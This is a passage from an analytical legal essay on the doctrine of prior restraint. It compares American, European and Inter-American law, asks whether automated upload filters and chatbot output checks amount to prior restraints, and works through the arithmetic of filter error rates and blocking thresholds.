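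Blocking is also easier than prosecuting. Emerson writes that a censor can suppress a work "by a simple stroke of the pen", without a jury or the standard of proof that a criminal trial requires. The censor's job is to find things to suppress, and finding nothing does not help the censor's career. Schmidt adds in *Prior Restraint and Censorship* that officials who review everything before publication tend to suppress when in doubt. Lee, Stewart and Peters note that a government may lack the resources to prosecute every publisher it would have censored.

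The expense of enforcing a valid law can protect speech when the law is vague. If a law depends on words such as "scandalous", the cost of a trial makes officials concentrate on serious cases and leave the doubtful ones alone. The expense protects nobody worth protecting when officials can easily recognise what the law forbids, as with a troopship's sailing date.

Finally, the public may never learn what it has lost. People can read a prosecuted article and decide whether the state was right, but they cannot read one that was refused a licence. Emerson notes that licensers usually work informally and give few reasons that anyone could criticise. Punishment can also deprive the public of articles without its knowledge, when nervous editors decide not to commission them. Injunctions tend to attract publicity, but White remarked that even in 1971 the most sensitive documents stayed sealed in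 the court's records, so he thought a ruling for the government would have given other courts little guidance.

Some publishers have preferred licensing because it tells them in advance what they may print, so they do not risk prison by guessing wrong. The American film industry set up its own private censorship partly for this reason. Emerson accepted that licensing suits individual publishers but thought it bad for society, because it produces less speech overall and ignores bolder people who would rather take the risk of punishment.

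### Jeffries's case against the category

In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), Jeffries argued that lawyers should stop treating prior restraint as a separate category. He accepted the traditional case against official licensing but objected to grouping injunctions with it. Under licensing, everybody must submit everything to an official. An injunction normally comes from a judge who has heard both sides, and it binds named people on a particular subject. Emerson's reasons for distrusting prior restraint do not transfer easily from licensing to injunctions, and he said he was mainly considering licensing. An injunction can be gentler than a criminal statute, since a publisher learns what is forbidden before risking jail. Schmidt, who shares the traditional hostility to censors, agrees that injunctions lack many of the worst faults of licensing.

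Jeffries also thought that the label distracts judges from more important matters, above all how much lawful speech a rule suppresses. The main defect of the order against Near was that it covered truthful attacks on corrupt officials, and a criminal statute in the same words would have been about as dangerous. In the Pentagon Papers case, the newspapers won because the government had asked for the wrong remedy. The Court never decided whether the government could have jailed their editors for the same articles, and the government did not prosecute the newspapers.

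The label can also be stretched or avoided. Helle (1994), in *Prior Restraint by the Backdoor*, mentions a leading press lawyer who was tempted to call everything a prior restraint because of the taboo attached to the term. In Alexander v. United States (1993), a jury found seven items from a man's adult bookshops obscene, and the government then took his businesses and destroyed the stock, most of which no court had found unlawful. The Supreme Court held that this was a punishment and not a prior restraint. Kennedy (2022), in *Prior Restraints on Speech*, quotes the Court's definition, which covers official orders "issued in advance of the time that such communications are to occur". The owner remained free to open another bookshop, so the heavy presumption against prior restraints did not apply to the seizure.

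Scordato (1989) is even more sceptical than Jeffries. He finds the usual justifications incoherent and would keep the term only for literal restraints, such as seizing copies before anyone can distribute them. By that test, the order against Near was not a prior restraint, because he could have printed another issue and been jailed for it.

Two years before Jeffries wrote, Blasi defended the older category, which groups licensing with injunctions. He argued that officials overuse both, that both require a ruling in the abstract, and that both treat controversial speech as an unusually hazardous activity that needs clearance. The first two claims are matters of degree, since a careful judge may avoid the faults of a careless licenser.

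One rule of American law does make injunctions severe. A person who disobeys an injunction generally cannot argue at the contempt hearing that it was unconstitutional. In Walker v. City of Birmingham (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who had marched in defiance of a court order, without deciding whether the order was valid. People who break a criminal statute or ignore an unconstitutional licensing law can raise that defence. A newspaper under an injunction must therefore obey until a higher court lifts it, which is the freeze that Bickel described. Jeffries's supporters can answer that courts should change this rule instead of building a doctrine on it.

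On balance, Jeffries argues persuasively that calling something a prior restraint does not show how dangerous it is. The reasons for distrust still apply to any system with the features that prompted them, such as universal review, an official who loses nothing by refusing, or a long wait for a judge. Oakes (1982), in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers*, quotes the constitutional scholar Paul Freund's call for "more particularistic analysis", and the Supreme Court's film cases come close to that kind of analysis.

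### The Freedman safeguards

Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a State Board of Censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court still allowed film censorship, as it had in principle four years earlier, but ruled that a state could require submission only if its procedure had three safeguards.

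The first is that the censor must prove that the film falls outside constitutional protection. The second is that any restraint before a court rules must be brief. The censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it within a short, fixed period, and may only preserve the status quo in the meantime. The third is that a court must reach a final decision promptly, because a mistaken refusal may discourage a cinema owner even while it is under appeal.

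Maryland's law had none of these. The board had no deadline, and after a refusal the exhibitor had to sue and persuade the judges while the film stayed off the screen. In the only reported case that showed the timing, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in all three reported cases. This record shows that the board's mistakes could last for months, but not how often it made them, because three cases are few and exhibitors had little reason to pay for an appeal unless they had a strong case. The Justices pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a better model. Under it, a judge held a hearing within a day of the two sides' filing their arguments and ruled within two days after the hearing.

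The safeguards were hard to meet. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that gave the censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. Schmidt describes film censorship as "smothered by stringent procedural requirements". Censorship had been attractive because it was easy, and it no longer was once a board had to justify every refusal to a judge within days. Maryland rewrote its law and kept its board until 1981, longer than any other state.

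### Three legal answers

The United States comes close to banning prior restraint, with exceptions. Courts readily issue injunctions against obscenity, fraud and false advertising, as Lee and colleagues note, and against copyright infringement. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* explains that a city may also require permits for marches if the rules concern only time, place and manner. Former intelligence officers face something much closer to licensing. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a contract that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review, and let the government take the profits of a book he had published without that review.

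The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that binds most of Latin America, has a stricter text. Article 13 provides that freedom of expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship", but allows states to impose liability afterwards. Its one express exception lets them censor public entertainments in advance, solely to control children's and adolescents' access. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Chile had violated Article 13 by banning *The Last Temptation of Christ*. Chile could lawfully have set an age limit, but its courts annulled the film board's approval for adult audiences, which banned the film for everyone.

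The European Convention on Human Rights does not ban prior restraint. In Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom (1991), the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) held that prior restraints are permissible but call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for the press, because "news is a perishable commodity". The case concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. In 1986 English courts had ordered the two newspapers not to report his allegations. The ECtHR accepted the orders until July 1987, when the book came out in the United States, and found a violation only in keeping them in place after the information was no longer secret. It tolerated about a year of restraint, whereas the American Justices had refused to extend one of about two weeks. The facts differed, but the European judges also asked whether the restriction was necessary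 at each stage, while the Americans started by presuming the restraint before them invalid.

Later European cases focus on procedure. In Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey (2012), a Turkish court had ordered a block on one website, hosted on Google Sites, that was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The telecommunications authority said it could block the site only by blocking all of Google Sites, so Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic website. The order was preventive and came before any court had ruled on the accusation. The ECtHR found a violation. It held that such restraints need a legal framework that ensures tight control over their scope and effective judicial review, and that the Turkish judges had never considered how much lawful material would disappear. A year later, in Cumhuriyet Vakfı and Others v. Turkey, about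 an interim order against a newspaper, the ECtHR called for a "close examination of the procedural safeguards embedded in the system", as Vargas Penagos notes. This resembles Freedman, but the ECtHR set no fixed conditions that every system must meet. The EU's top court later drew on the same case law in Poland's lawsuit over copyright filters.

Some national constitutions in Europe are more categorical. Germany's Basic Law states that there shall be no censorship. Poland's constitution forbids preventive censorship of the media and licensing of the press, though it lets Parliament require permits for radio and television stations. The German Constitutional Court interprets Germany's ban as covering only censorship before publication, chiefly schemes that require an authority's prior approval of a work. German judges can still order a newspaper not to print a particular claim about someone,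 so the injunction in Near's case, the standard American example of a prior restraint, would not automatically be censorship in Germany.

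## Whether an automated filter is a prior restraint

An upload filter differs from a licensing board in obvious ways. A company usually runs it, nobody applies for permission, and most posts appear at once. Many scholars still classify upload filters as prior restraints. Their argument has four premises:

1. The filter acts before publication.
2. No court has ruled that the post is unlawful.
3. The speaker has to act to undo the block.
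4. The state is answerable for the block, because it ordered the filter, induced the company to install it, or failed to regulate it.

The state's part causes most of the disagreement, since American and German rules against censorship bind only public authorities.

### Timing and the missing judge

As Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, more accurate software does not remove the objection, because even a filter that never made a mistake would act before publication.

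Most posts pass through an automated filter without noticeable delay, which is the usual reply to calling it a prior restraint. Vargas Penagos accepts that automated tools work immediately, whereas film boards made people wait. But a mistaken block lasts until an appeal succeeds, and a post held for human review has to wait in a queue. Easy approval also doesn't show that a system is harmless, since Ronald Freedman won his case although Maryland's censors would have passed the film.

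Vargas Penagos thinks a filter is closer to an injunction than to a licensing board, because users upload without expecting any restriction and are then stopped. The comparison makes filters look better than they are, because they examine everybody's posts without a hearing.

The absence of a court ruling is a weaker ground. According to the legal scholar Dawn Nunziato, whom Vargas Penagos cites, a filter is a prior restraint because it restricts content before any judicial decision. But a platform that deletes a post a week after publication also acts without a judicial decision, so by this reasoning almost every takedown would be a prior restraint. The argument is stronger if it also relies on the filter acting before publication, because a post that was public for a week had some readers, who could copy it or protest its removal.

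Platforms mostly enforce their own terms, so there is often nothing for a judge to rule on. In other cases a judge has already ruled. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2019 that a national court may order a platform to block copies of a post that the court has found unlawful. But the national court ruled only on the original post, so if a journalist quotes that post in order to criticise it, no judge has considered the journalist's post.

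### Publishing somewhere else

A post that is taken down has at least had an audience for a while. Vargas Penagos points out that a mistakenly blocked post has never been free of interference, and that it stays blocked unless its author appeals. Every platform has its own appeals procedure, and few users know enough about free-speech law to argue a case. Under the rules the Supreme Court set in Freedman v. Maryland, by contrast, the censor had to go to court.

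Defenders of filters answer that the author can publish elsewhere. A seventeenth-century printer who was refused a licence could not lawfully print the book anywhere in England, whereas a block on YouTube applies only to YouTube.

The strength of this answer depends on the author's other outlets. Someone loses very little when a gardening forum rejects their comment. A small business or campaign that built its audience on Facebook over ten years can't take that audience to another site. Platforms also share lists of banned files, so one company's mistake can get a video blocked on several services. The answer is weakest when a law requires every large platform to filter for the same material, because the author then faces a similar filter on each one.

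### The platform as a private editor

The First Amendment binds governments but not private companies, a principle lawyers call the state-action rule. A user therefore generally has no First Amendment claim against a platform that blocks a post on its own initiative.

American law may even protect the filter. Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. Florida's law barred them from banning political candidates, among other things, and the Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered how the laws might apply to services such as private messaging and online marketplaces. As the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains, the majority also advised the lower courts that Facebook and YouTube "are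 making expressive choices" protected by the First Amendment when they use their own standards to choose and arrange posts in their main feeds. The Court relied on earlier rulings that newspapers could refuse to print politicians' replies and parade organisers could turn away a group of marchers.

On this reasoning, a platform that blocks an upload under its own rules is closer to an editor rejecting an article than to a censor. But the Court discussed only main feeds, and Justice Samuel Alito dismissed that part of the opinion as nonbinding. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, interprets the opinion as protecting only choices that enforce a platform's content guidelines. Most upload filters would pass that test, since they usually exist to enforce guidelines.

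The justices were less sure about AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* quotes the separate opinions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the First Amendment protected an algorithm that carries out a human decision to remove certain views, even if nobody checks each removal. She was unsure about a platform that asks a language model to remove "hateful" posts, because a person may never have decided what counts as hateful. Justice Alito asked whether decisions that even a model's programmers can't explain are as expressive as an editor's. *Machine Manipulation*, a law review article, goes further and calls AI moderation a significant departure from all earlier editorial practice.

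Barrett's distinction separates the two ways of using a language model fairly well. A model that applies a long policy such as Meta's mostly carries out choices that people wrote down, while a model with a one-line instruction makes most of the choices itself. Even if courts denied the second kind of filter First Amendment protection, it would not become a prior restraint, though legislatures would have more freedom to regulate it. To challenge the block itself under the First Amendment, the user would still have to show that the government was behind it.

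### When official pressure makes a private block public

*Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) examines informal pressure by officials on private companies, known as "jawboning". It describes how American police and prosecutors suppressed lurid books and films in the 1950s, largely without going to court. They sent booksellers lists of titles they considered unsuitable. They also watched new films before the first showing and advised cinema owners to cut or drop them. Almost everyone complied, and prosecutions were very rare. A New York police captain had asked a House committee in 1952, "What happens in the interim?", explaining that the courts were unattractive because an obscenity case took months.

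The Supreme Court dealt with government pressure on a private distributor in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices listing objectionable publications, reminding him that it could recommend prosecution and that the police had the lists too. The distributor withdrew the books, and a police officer visited to see what he had done. The commission said it was only giving advice, but the Court held that his compliance was not voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional. The "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, which the Court repeated in the Pentagon Papers case, comes from this decision. The decision is also the best American precedent for the claim that a state can be answerable for a block that a private company carries out.

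*Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a later case about nursing homes, made that claim harder to prove. The Court held that a private decision normally counts as the state's only if the state coerced it or encouraged it very strongly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts this with the more generous approach in *Bantam Books*. According to the Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech*, people have lost when they sued companies as state actors because officials had made vague threats or mere requests.

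Suing the official is more promising. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in certain unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the National Rifle Association (NRA). Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA that May. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA's claim go ahead, assuming at that stage that the allegations were true. Sotomayor (2024) explained in the opinion that officials may criticise a group as forcefully as they like and urge others to shun it, but may not do something that a reasonable person would understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute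 them. Courts may look at the official's authority, the wording and how the recipient reacted, but no single factor is decisive.

Lakier reads the decision as a complete ban on using threats or inducements to suppress speech, even if the attempt fails. Several lower courts had required more, including the Ninth Circuit, which in 2023 looked for threats strong enough to "overwhelm the private party". Lakier's reading fits the opinion better, since Sotomayor asked how the communication would reasonably be understood and did not require that it overwhelm the recipient. Even so, the Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025, ruling that the law had been too unclear in 2018 to hold Vullo personally liable.

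Companies that carry other people's speech often give in to mild pressure, because one item matters little to them. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, hinted that stations playing songs in favour of drugs might lose their licences. Some weeks later it circulated a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped them, and some dropped everything by certain artists. Steel companies, by contrast, raised their prices again within a year of President Kennedy's campaign against their price increases, since prices were central to their business. A platform has even less reason than a radio station to defend a single post. A filter also makes compliance easier to hide, because it blocks a video before the public sees it, whereas listeners may notice when a familiar song is dropped.

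That also makes it difficult for users to win in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the pressure was unlawful, because it held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had not shown that the government probably caused the restrictions on their own posts and would do so again. The platforms had their own rules on medical misinformation, and Lakier notes plentiful evidence that they refused government requests. A user whose post is blocked by a filter has an even harder task, since the reason may lie in a threshold or a prompt that only the company can see.

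The parties settled in March 2026. Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the decree bars three federal agencies from threatening or directing five platforms to suppress protected speech. The decree covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden Consent Decree* describes the ban as permanent. The government can still share information and say that a post is wrong. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, notes that the decree is a negotiated settlement with no finding or admission of censorship. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits Challenging Biden Administration’s Alleged Social Media* (2026) cites a district court's earlier finding that officials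 had probably caused platforms to remove certain plaintiffs.

According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The New Jawboning* (2026), pressure has continued under the Trump administration, which condemns its predecessor's censorship while using the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to coerce the companies that carry speech.

A statute can exert the same pressure openly. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made booksellers liable for obscene books they didn't know they stocked. The Court reasoned that under such a rule, booksellers would sell only books they had inspected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) similarly opposes upload filters when the law requires them or when the legal risk of not filtering makes them effectively compulsory.

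### Europe's duty to protect speakers

European governments have relied heavily on agreements with platforms. *Upload-Filters* (Heldt, 2019) describes one such arrangement. In 2015 the European Commission brought interior ministers, the police agency Europol and the largest internet companies together in a forum on harmful content. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft signed a code of conduct on hate speech in 2016, and a shared database of hashes of terrorist material followed in 2017. A few months later the companies reported that they were stopping most unwanted content before it went online.

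Heldt argues that the effect on users is the same whether a government passes a law or reaches an understanding with the companies. Heldt borrows the phrase "invisible handshake" for such an understanding. But users can challenge a public act in court, whereas a block under the platform's terms appears to be a private matter. The German ban on censorship doesn't easily cover such an understanding, since most German scholars apply the ban only to the state. A minority would extend it, and the jurist Martin Löffler argued as early as 1969 that it should cover private bodies with a significant influence on intellectual life.

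Heldt proposes putting such arrangements into law, so that users can see who is responsible and sue. David Kaye, then the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, advised states in 2018 to avoid laws and informal arrangements that require proactive filtering, which he thought "likely to amount to pre-publication censorship". Heldt's proposal would make the state answerable, but it wouldn't make the filter better at recognising satire. A bad statute can also spread the same mistakes to platforms that never joined the agreement.

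The European Convention on Human Rights goes further than American law, because a state can violate it by failing to protect one private party's speech from another. Vargas Penagos explains that the Convention still does not bind the platform directly. The state must provide adequate safeguards, but this duty has limits. In *Appleby and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre refused to let campaigners collect signatures there. The ECtHR found no violation because they could campaign elsewhere, though it left open that it might find one if a private ban made effective expression impossible.

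The duty can also be a reason to use filters. States must protect people from incitement to violence, and in *Sanchez v. France* (2023) the ECtHR considered "a minimum degree of subsequent moderation or automatic filtering" desirable for catching clearly unlawful comments quickly. The DSA lets platforms look for illegal content voluntarily, but requires them to enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. Scholars disagree about whether a user can invoke freedom of expression directly against a platform under this rule.

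The European version of the fourth premise is therefore easier to satisfy, but satisfying it has weaker consequences, because a court would examine the safeguards around the filter and might well approve it. In the United States a user can rarely show that the state is responsible, but if one does, the government has to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. A voluntary filter on Facebook may be protected speech in Ohio and a restriction that the state has to keep within limits in France.

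### Seven hard cases

Whether a particular filter is a prior restraint depends mostly on whether the law compels the check, whether the speaker can get past it, whether the speaker learns of it, how much speech it covers, and whether other outlets remain open.

Suppose a social network's software finds a reply abusive and asks the writer to reconsider. She presses "post" anyway and the reply appears. The ECtHR treats any "formality" or "condition" on expression as an interference, so read literally, that includes this prompt. But calling it a prior restraint would make the term almost meaningless, because the writer knows about the check and has the final say. The answer changes if the message adds that the network will report her to the police, because she would then be only formally free to ignore it, as the booksellers were in the 1950s.

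Spam filtering challenges the whole argument. A spam filter acts before delivery and without a court ruling, and the sender has to object, yet few people call it censorship. One reason is that an email filter serves the recipient, who has no duty to read anything and can usually open the spam folder. A social network's spam filter is a closer case because the company chooses what counts as spam and readers may have no folder to check, but it still isn't a prior restraint by the state. If a ministry ordered email companies to treat an opposition party's newsletters as spam, the same software would be enforcing a prior restraint. Without such compulsion, the filter's timing, the lack of a ruling and the burden on the sender are not enough to make it one.

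A newspaper that approves each reader's comment is doing what it has always done with letters. The scale is small, and a rejected reader can comment in many other places. The law can still turn this choice into an obligation, because an editor who checks comments to avoid ruinous damages isn't choosing entirely freely. In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), the ECtHR let Estonia hold a news site liable for hateful comments that had stayed up for six weeks, although the site had a word filter and a button for reporting comments. Two dissenting judges objected that a site required to remove comments it doesn't know about will monitor everything, which amounts to a blanket prior restraint. Within a year, a smaller chamber of the ECtHR that included both dissenters rejected liability in a Hungarian case, because expecting sites to foresee unlawful comments demanded "excessive and impracticable forethought".

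Advertisement review looks the most like licensing, since the advertiser submits the text and can publish only after approval. In the United States, a review that the platform runs for its own reasons is not an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the First Amendment restricts only state action. Even a review required by the government might be constitutional there. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court noted that the traditional doctrine of prior restraint may not apply to commercial speech and suggested that a regulator could consider previewing a utility's advertisements. Advertisers also expect the wait and can plan for it. Political advertisements deserve more protection, because a review that ends after election day has the effect of a ban.

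Matching uploads against known child abuse images has nearly every feature that makes other filters suspect. It covers every upload, the user cannot override it, and a platform may have good reason not to alert someone the police want to investigate. The filter is acceptable because no caption or news purpose makes such an image lawful to publish, so the software has hardly any context to miss. A state that compels the matching imposes a prior restraint, but a justified one, which makes this the best counterexample to any general rule against screening in advance. A wrong match can still block an innocent photograph, so users need a way to have a person review it.

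A legally required copyright filter is the clearest prior restraint of the seven. EU law makes large platforms liable for unlicensed works unless they make their best efforts to keep them off the service. The CJEU held in 2022 that this in effect requires platforms to review uploads beforehand, using automated tools if there are too many to review otherwise. The legislature is therefore responsible for the filtering, even though companies choose the software. Other outlets are less help to a blocked uploader because rival video platforms have the same duty. The same song may also be lawful in a parody but unlawful in a plain copy. The court nevertheless upheld the law because of its safeguards. YouTube already ran Content ID voluntarily, so the EU turned a private practice into a legal requirement without much change to the software.

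Chatbots raise the question of whose speech the filter stops. Many companies run a second check on an answer before the user sees it. Eugene Volokh writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that he, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the First Amendment generally protects AI output. On that view, a company that withholds an answer resembles a newspaper that drops its own article, and a law requiring the check would restrict both the company and the people who want the answer.

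The user has a better claim when the chatbot is a writing tool. Someone who asks for help with a pamphlet and gets a refusal can still write it without help or try another model, including one that runs on a home computer. If a law required every model to refuse the same subjects, that person could only write it without help. A court reviewing the refusal would also have less material to review than the judges who reviewed film boards, because there might be no finished pamphlet.

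## What filter mistakes cost

Suppose users send a platform 100 million posts, and 0.5% of them, or 500,000, break a rule. An upload filter catches 95% of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags 1% of the 99.5 million permitted ones. It blocks 475,000 forbidden posts, misses 25,000, and blocks 995,000 permitted posts. About two-thirds of the 1,470,000 blocked posts break no rule, so the filter's precision is 32%.

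Permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 199 to 1 here, so a small error rate among them produces more blocks than a high success rate among the forbidden ones. Catching every forbidden post would raise precision only to 33%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the wrong blocks to 99,500 and raise precision to 83%. In general,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, r is the share of forbidden posts that the filter catches, and f is the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags. The table gives the precision of a filter that catches 95% of forbidden posts.

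| Base rate | 1% of permitted posts flagged | 0.1% of permitted posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 32% |

With the same error rates, a filter may work well against spam, which is common, and badly against terrorist propaganda, which is rare.

Platforms can have people check the posts that the software flags. If reviewers cleared nine in ten of the wrongly flagged posts and upheld every correct flag, precision would rise from 32% to 83%. At ten seconds a post, they would need about 4,100 hours, or 510 eight-hour shifts, for every 100 million uploads, and flagged posts would stay unpublished until someone reviewed them.

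According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, but about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, a combined total of more than 570,000 a day.

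### The cost rule

A low precision does not prove that a filter does more harm than good, because a miss may cost far more than a wrong block. Let p be the probability that a particular post breaks the rule, C_fp the cost of a wrong block and C_fn the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the post was permitted, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_fp. Publishing is a mistake only if the post was forbidden, so its expected cost is p·C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p·C_fn is greater than (1 − p)·C_fp, which rearranges to

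p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If missing a violation and wrongly blocking a post are equally bad, the platform should block any post that is more likely than not to break the rule. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, it should block at a probability of 1%, and if a wrong block is nine times as bad as a miss, it should wait until it is 90% sure. The filter with 32% precision is worth using as an automatic block only if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrong block. A miss could plausibly be that much worse for child abuse images, but this is hard to believe for rude jokes.

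A classifier's score may not be the p in this rule. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted posts, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. In that mixture, a post that scores 0.95 is 19 times as likely to be forbidden as permitted. On a platform where permitted posts outnumber forbidden ones by 199 to 1, a post with the same score has only about a 9% chance of being forbidden. A company that forgets to correct for this will block far too much without realizing it.

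The rule also doesn't specify whose harm counts. The author and the public bear most of the harm from a wrong block, so a company that considers only harm to itself will choose a lower threshold than one that considers harm to everyone. Meta explains one such judgement in its enforcement report. It removes sexual imagery by default to stop people sharing images of children or of adults who did not consent, and makes exceptions where the protest, educational or medical purpose is clear.

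Companies also change their minds about the costs. According to Social Media Today, Mark Zuckerberg decided in January 2025 that Meta was censoring too much. The company said its systems would need more confidence before removing a post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the change resulted in fewer removals in many policy areas, fewer removals before anyone complained, and fewer appeals and restorations. Zuckerberg had accepted in advance that Meta would catch less of the harmful material. Later that year, bullying, nudity and graphic violence all made up a larger share of what people saw on Facebook. Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in reviewers' training that affected how they labelled the samples, so the figures don't show how much harm the higher threshold let through.

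### Publishing first and reviewing quickly

So far the choice has been between blocking a post and leaving it up for good. A platform can also publish it, review it soon afterwards and remove it if necessary. If the removal comes after a fraction h of the harm has happened, a miss costs only h·C_fn, and the platform should block in advance only when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + h·C_fn)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking is 10% without later review. If a review removes the post after a tenth of the harm has occurred, h is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 53%.

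Fast review also reduces the harm of holding a post. If a hold destroys only a fraction d of a permitted post's value, the same reasoning gives a threshold of d·C_fp / (d·C_fp + h·C_fn). With both d and h at 0.1, the threshold is back at 10%. Fast review therefore favours publishing first only if a held post would lose its value faster than a published one would do its harm. This is often true of protest footage, but strangers can usually save a stolen nude photograph within an hour of its going online.

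The harm a post does in that hour depends on how many people see it. Facebook (2019) explains in a note on measuring harmful content that a few posts go viral very quickly while others go unseen. A platform can therefore publish most posts immediately and review those whose audience starts to grow, which would stop much of the harm from, say, a false rumour. This method is much weaker when a post can do harm with only a few viewers. For example, ten views may be enough to harm someone whose intimate picture is posted where their colleagues will see it.

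### What people lose when a filter is wrong

Some wrong blocks do little harm. Techdirt's *Upload Filters And The Internet Architecture* reports that in 2012 YouTube's copyright system briefly took down NASA's public-domain video of a landing on Mars. In 2016 YouTube's software removed a Harvard law professor's lecture because it contained short extracts from songs. These mistakes are irritating, but a lecture is usually still useful a week later.

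Political satire loses its relevance sooner. In August 2024 a Facebook user put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Democratic candidates for US president and vice-president, on a poster for the film *Dumb and Dumber* that shows the two characters pinching each other's nipples. Meta removed the post under a rule against derogatory sexualised images and, according to the Oversight Board (2024), restored it only after the Board drew its attention to the appeal. The Board published its decision in October, shortly before the election. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta Oversight Board greenlights ‘satirical’ image of Harris-Walz removed by platform*, the Board also criticised Meta for enforcing its bullying rule too broadly against satire.

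Matching filters can repeat a single mistake many times. Meta added a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man to its bank of forbidden images, and its software then removed the cartoon whenever somebody posted it. The Verge reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal corrected only one post, and the Oversight Board found that Meta had still not taken the cartoon out of the bank when the case reached it. The 215 appeals are a minimum count of the removals, since many users would have posted something else instead of appealing.

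Moderation often removes health information by mistake. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes how platforms often erase advice on reducing the harm from drugs because moderators treat it as promotion of drug use. This most hurts readers who would have taken the drug anyway and now do so without the advice. Verfassungsblog's *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error* (2022) describes similar damage from obscenity rules, which were meant to protect children but also caught sexual health information and non-sexual nudity. The author sees the same pattern in newer rules against extremist content.

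The most serious harm may be the loss of evidence. York and McSherry quote a 2020 report in which Human Rights Watch said there was "no way of knowing" how much potential evidence of serious crimes was disappearing. If a filter blocks a video of an air strike at upload, the witness may have the only copy, and may lose the phone or not survive the war.

Automated filters sometimes block a whole account. On 17 October 2026, the weekend of a protest organised by the No Kings movement in the United States, Meta's automated protections took the movement's Instagram account offline. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, attributed this to an AI tool connected to the account. The tool had been reading profiles and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the usual rate, which looked like bot activity. Nobody had judged the movement's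 posts, but it could not publish on the account while it was down. Many users suspected political pressure, and a technical explanation a day later was unlikely to persuade them all.

### Harm that removal cannot undo

The case for blocking in advance is strongest when people make copies. Suppose every visible copy of a video prompts three people to upload it again. Without a filter, one copy leads to three, then nine, then 27. If a filter blocks 80% of uploads, roughly the share of removed Christchurch copies that Facebook said it had stopped at upload, each visible copy leads to only 0.6 new visible ones on average, and the chain ends after an average of about 2.5 visible copies in total. The true number of re-uploads per copy is unknown and changes over time, but the example shows why the harm from a miss includes the copies that follow from it, and why an imperfect filter can still be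 very useful.

A live broadcast of an attack is harder to stop than later copies of it. Hash matching compares uploads with known files, and a live broadcast has no earlier file to match. A classifier would have to recognise the violence within seconds, and a threshold low enough to do that reliably would also interrupt broadcasts of paintball games and police raids. Upload filters are therefore mainly useful once somebody has added the recording to a list of known files.

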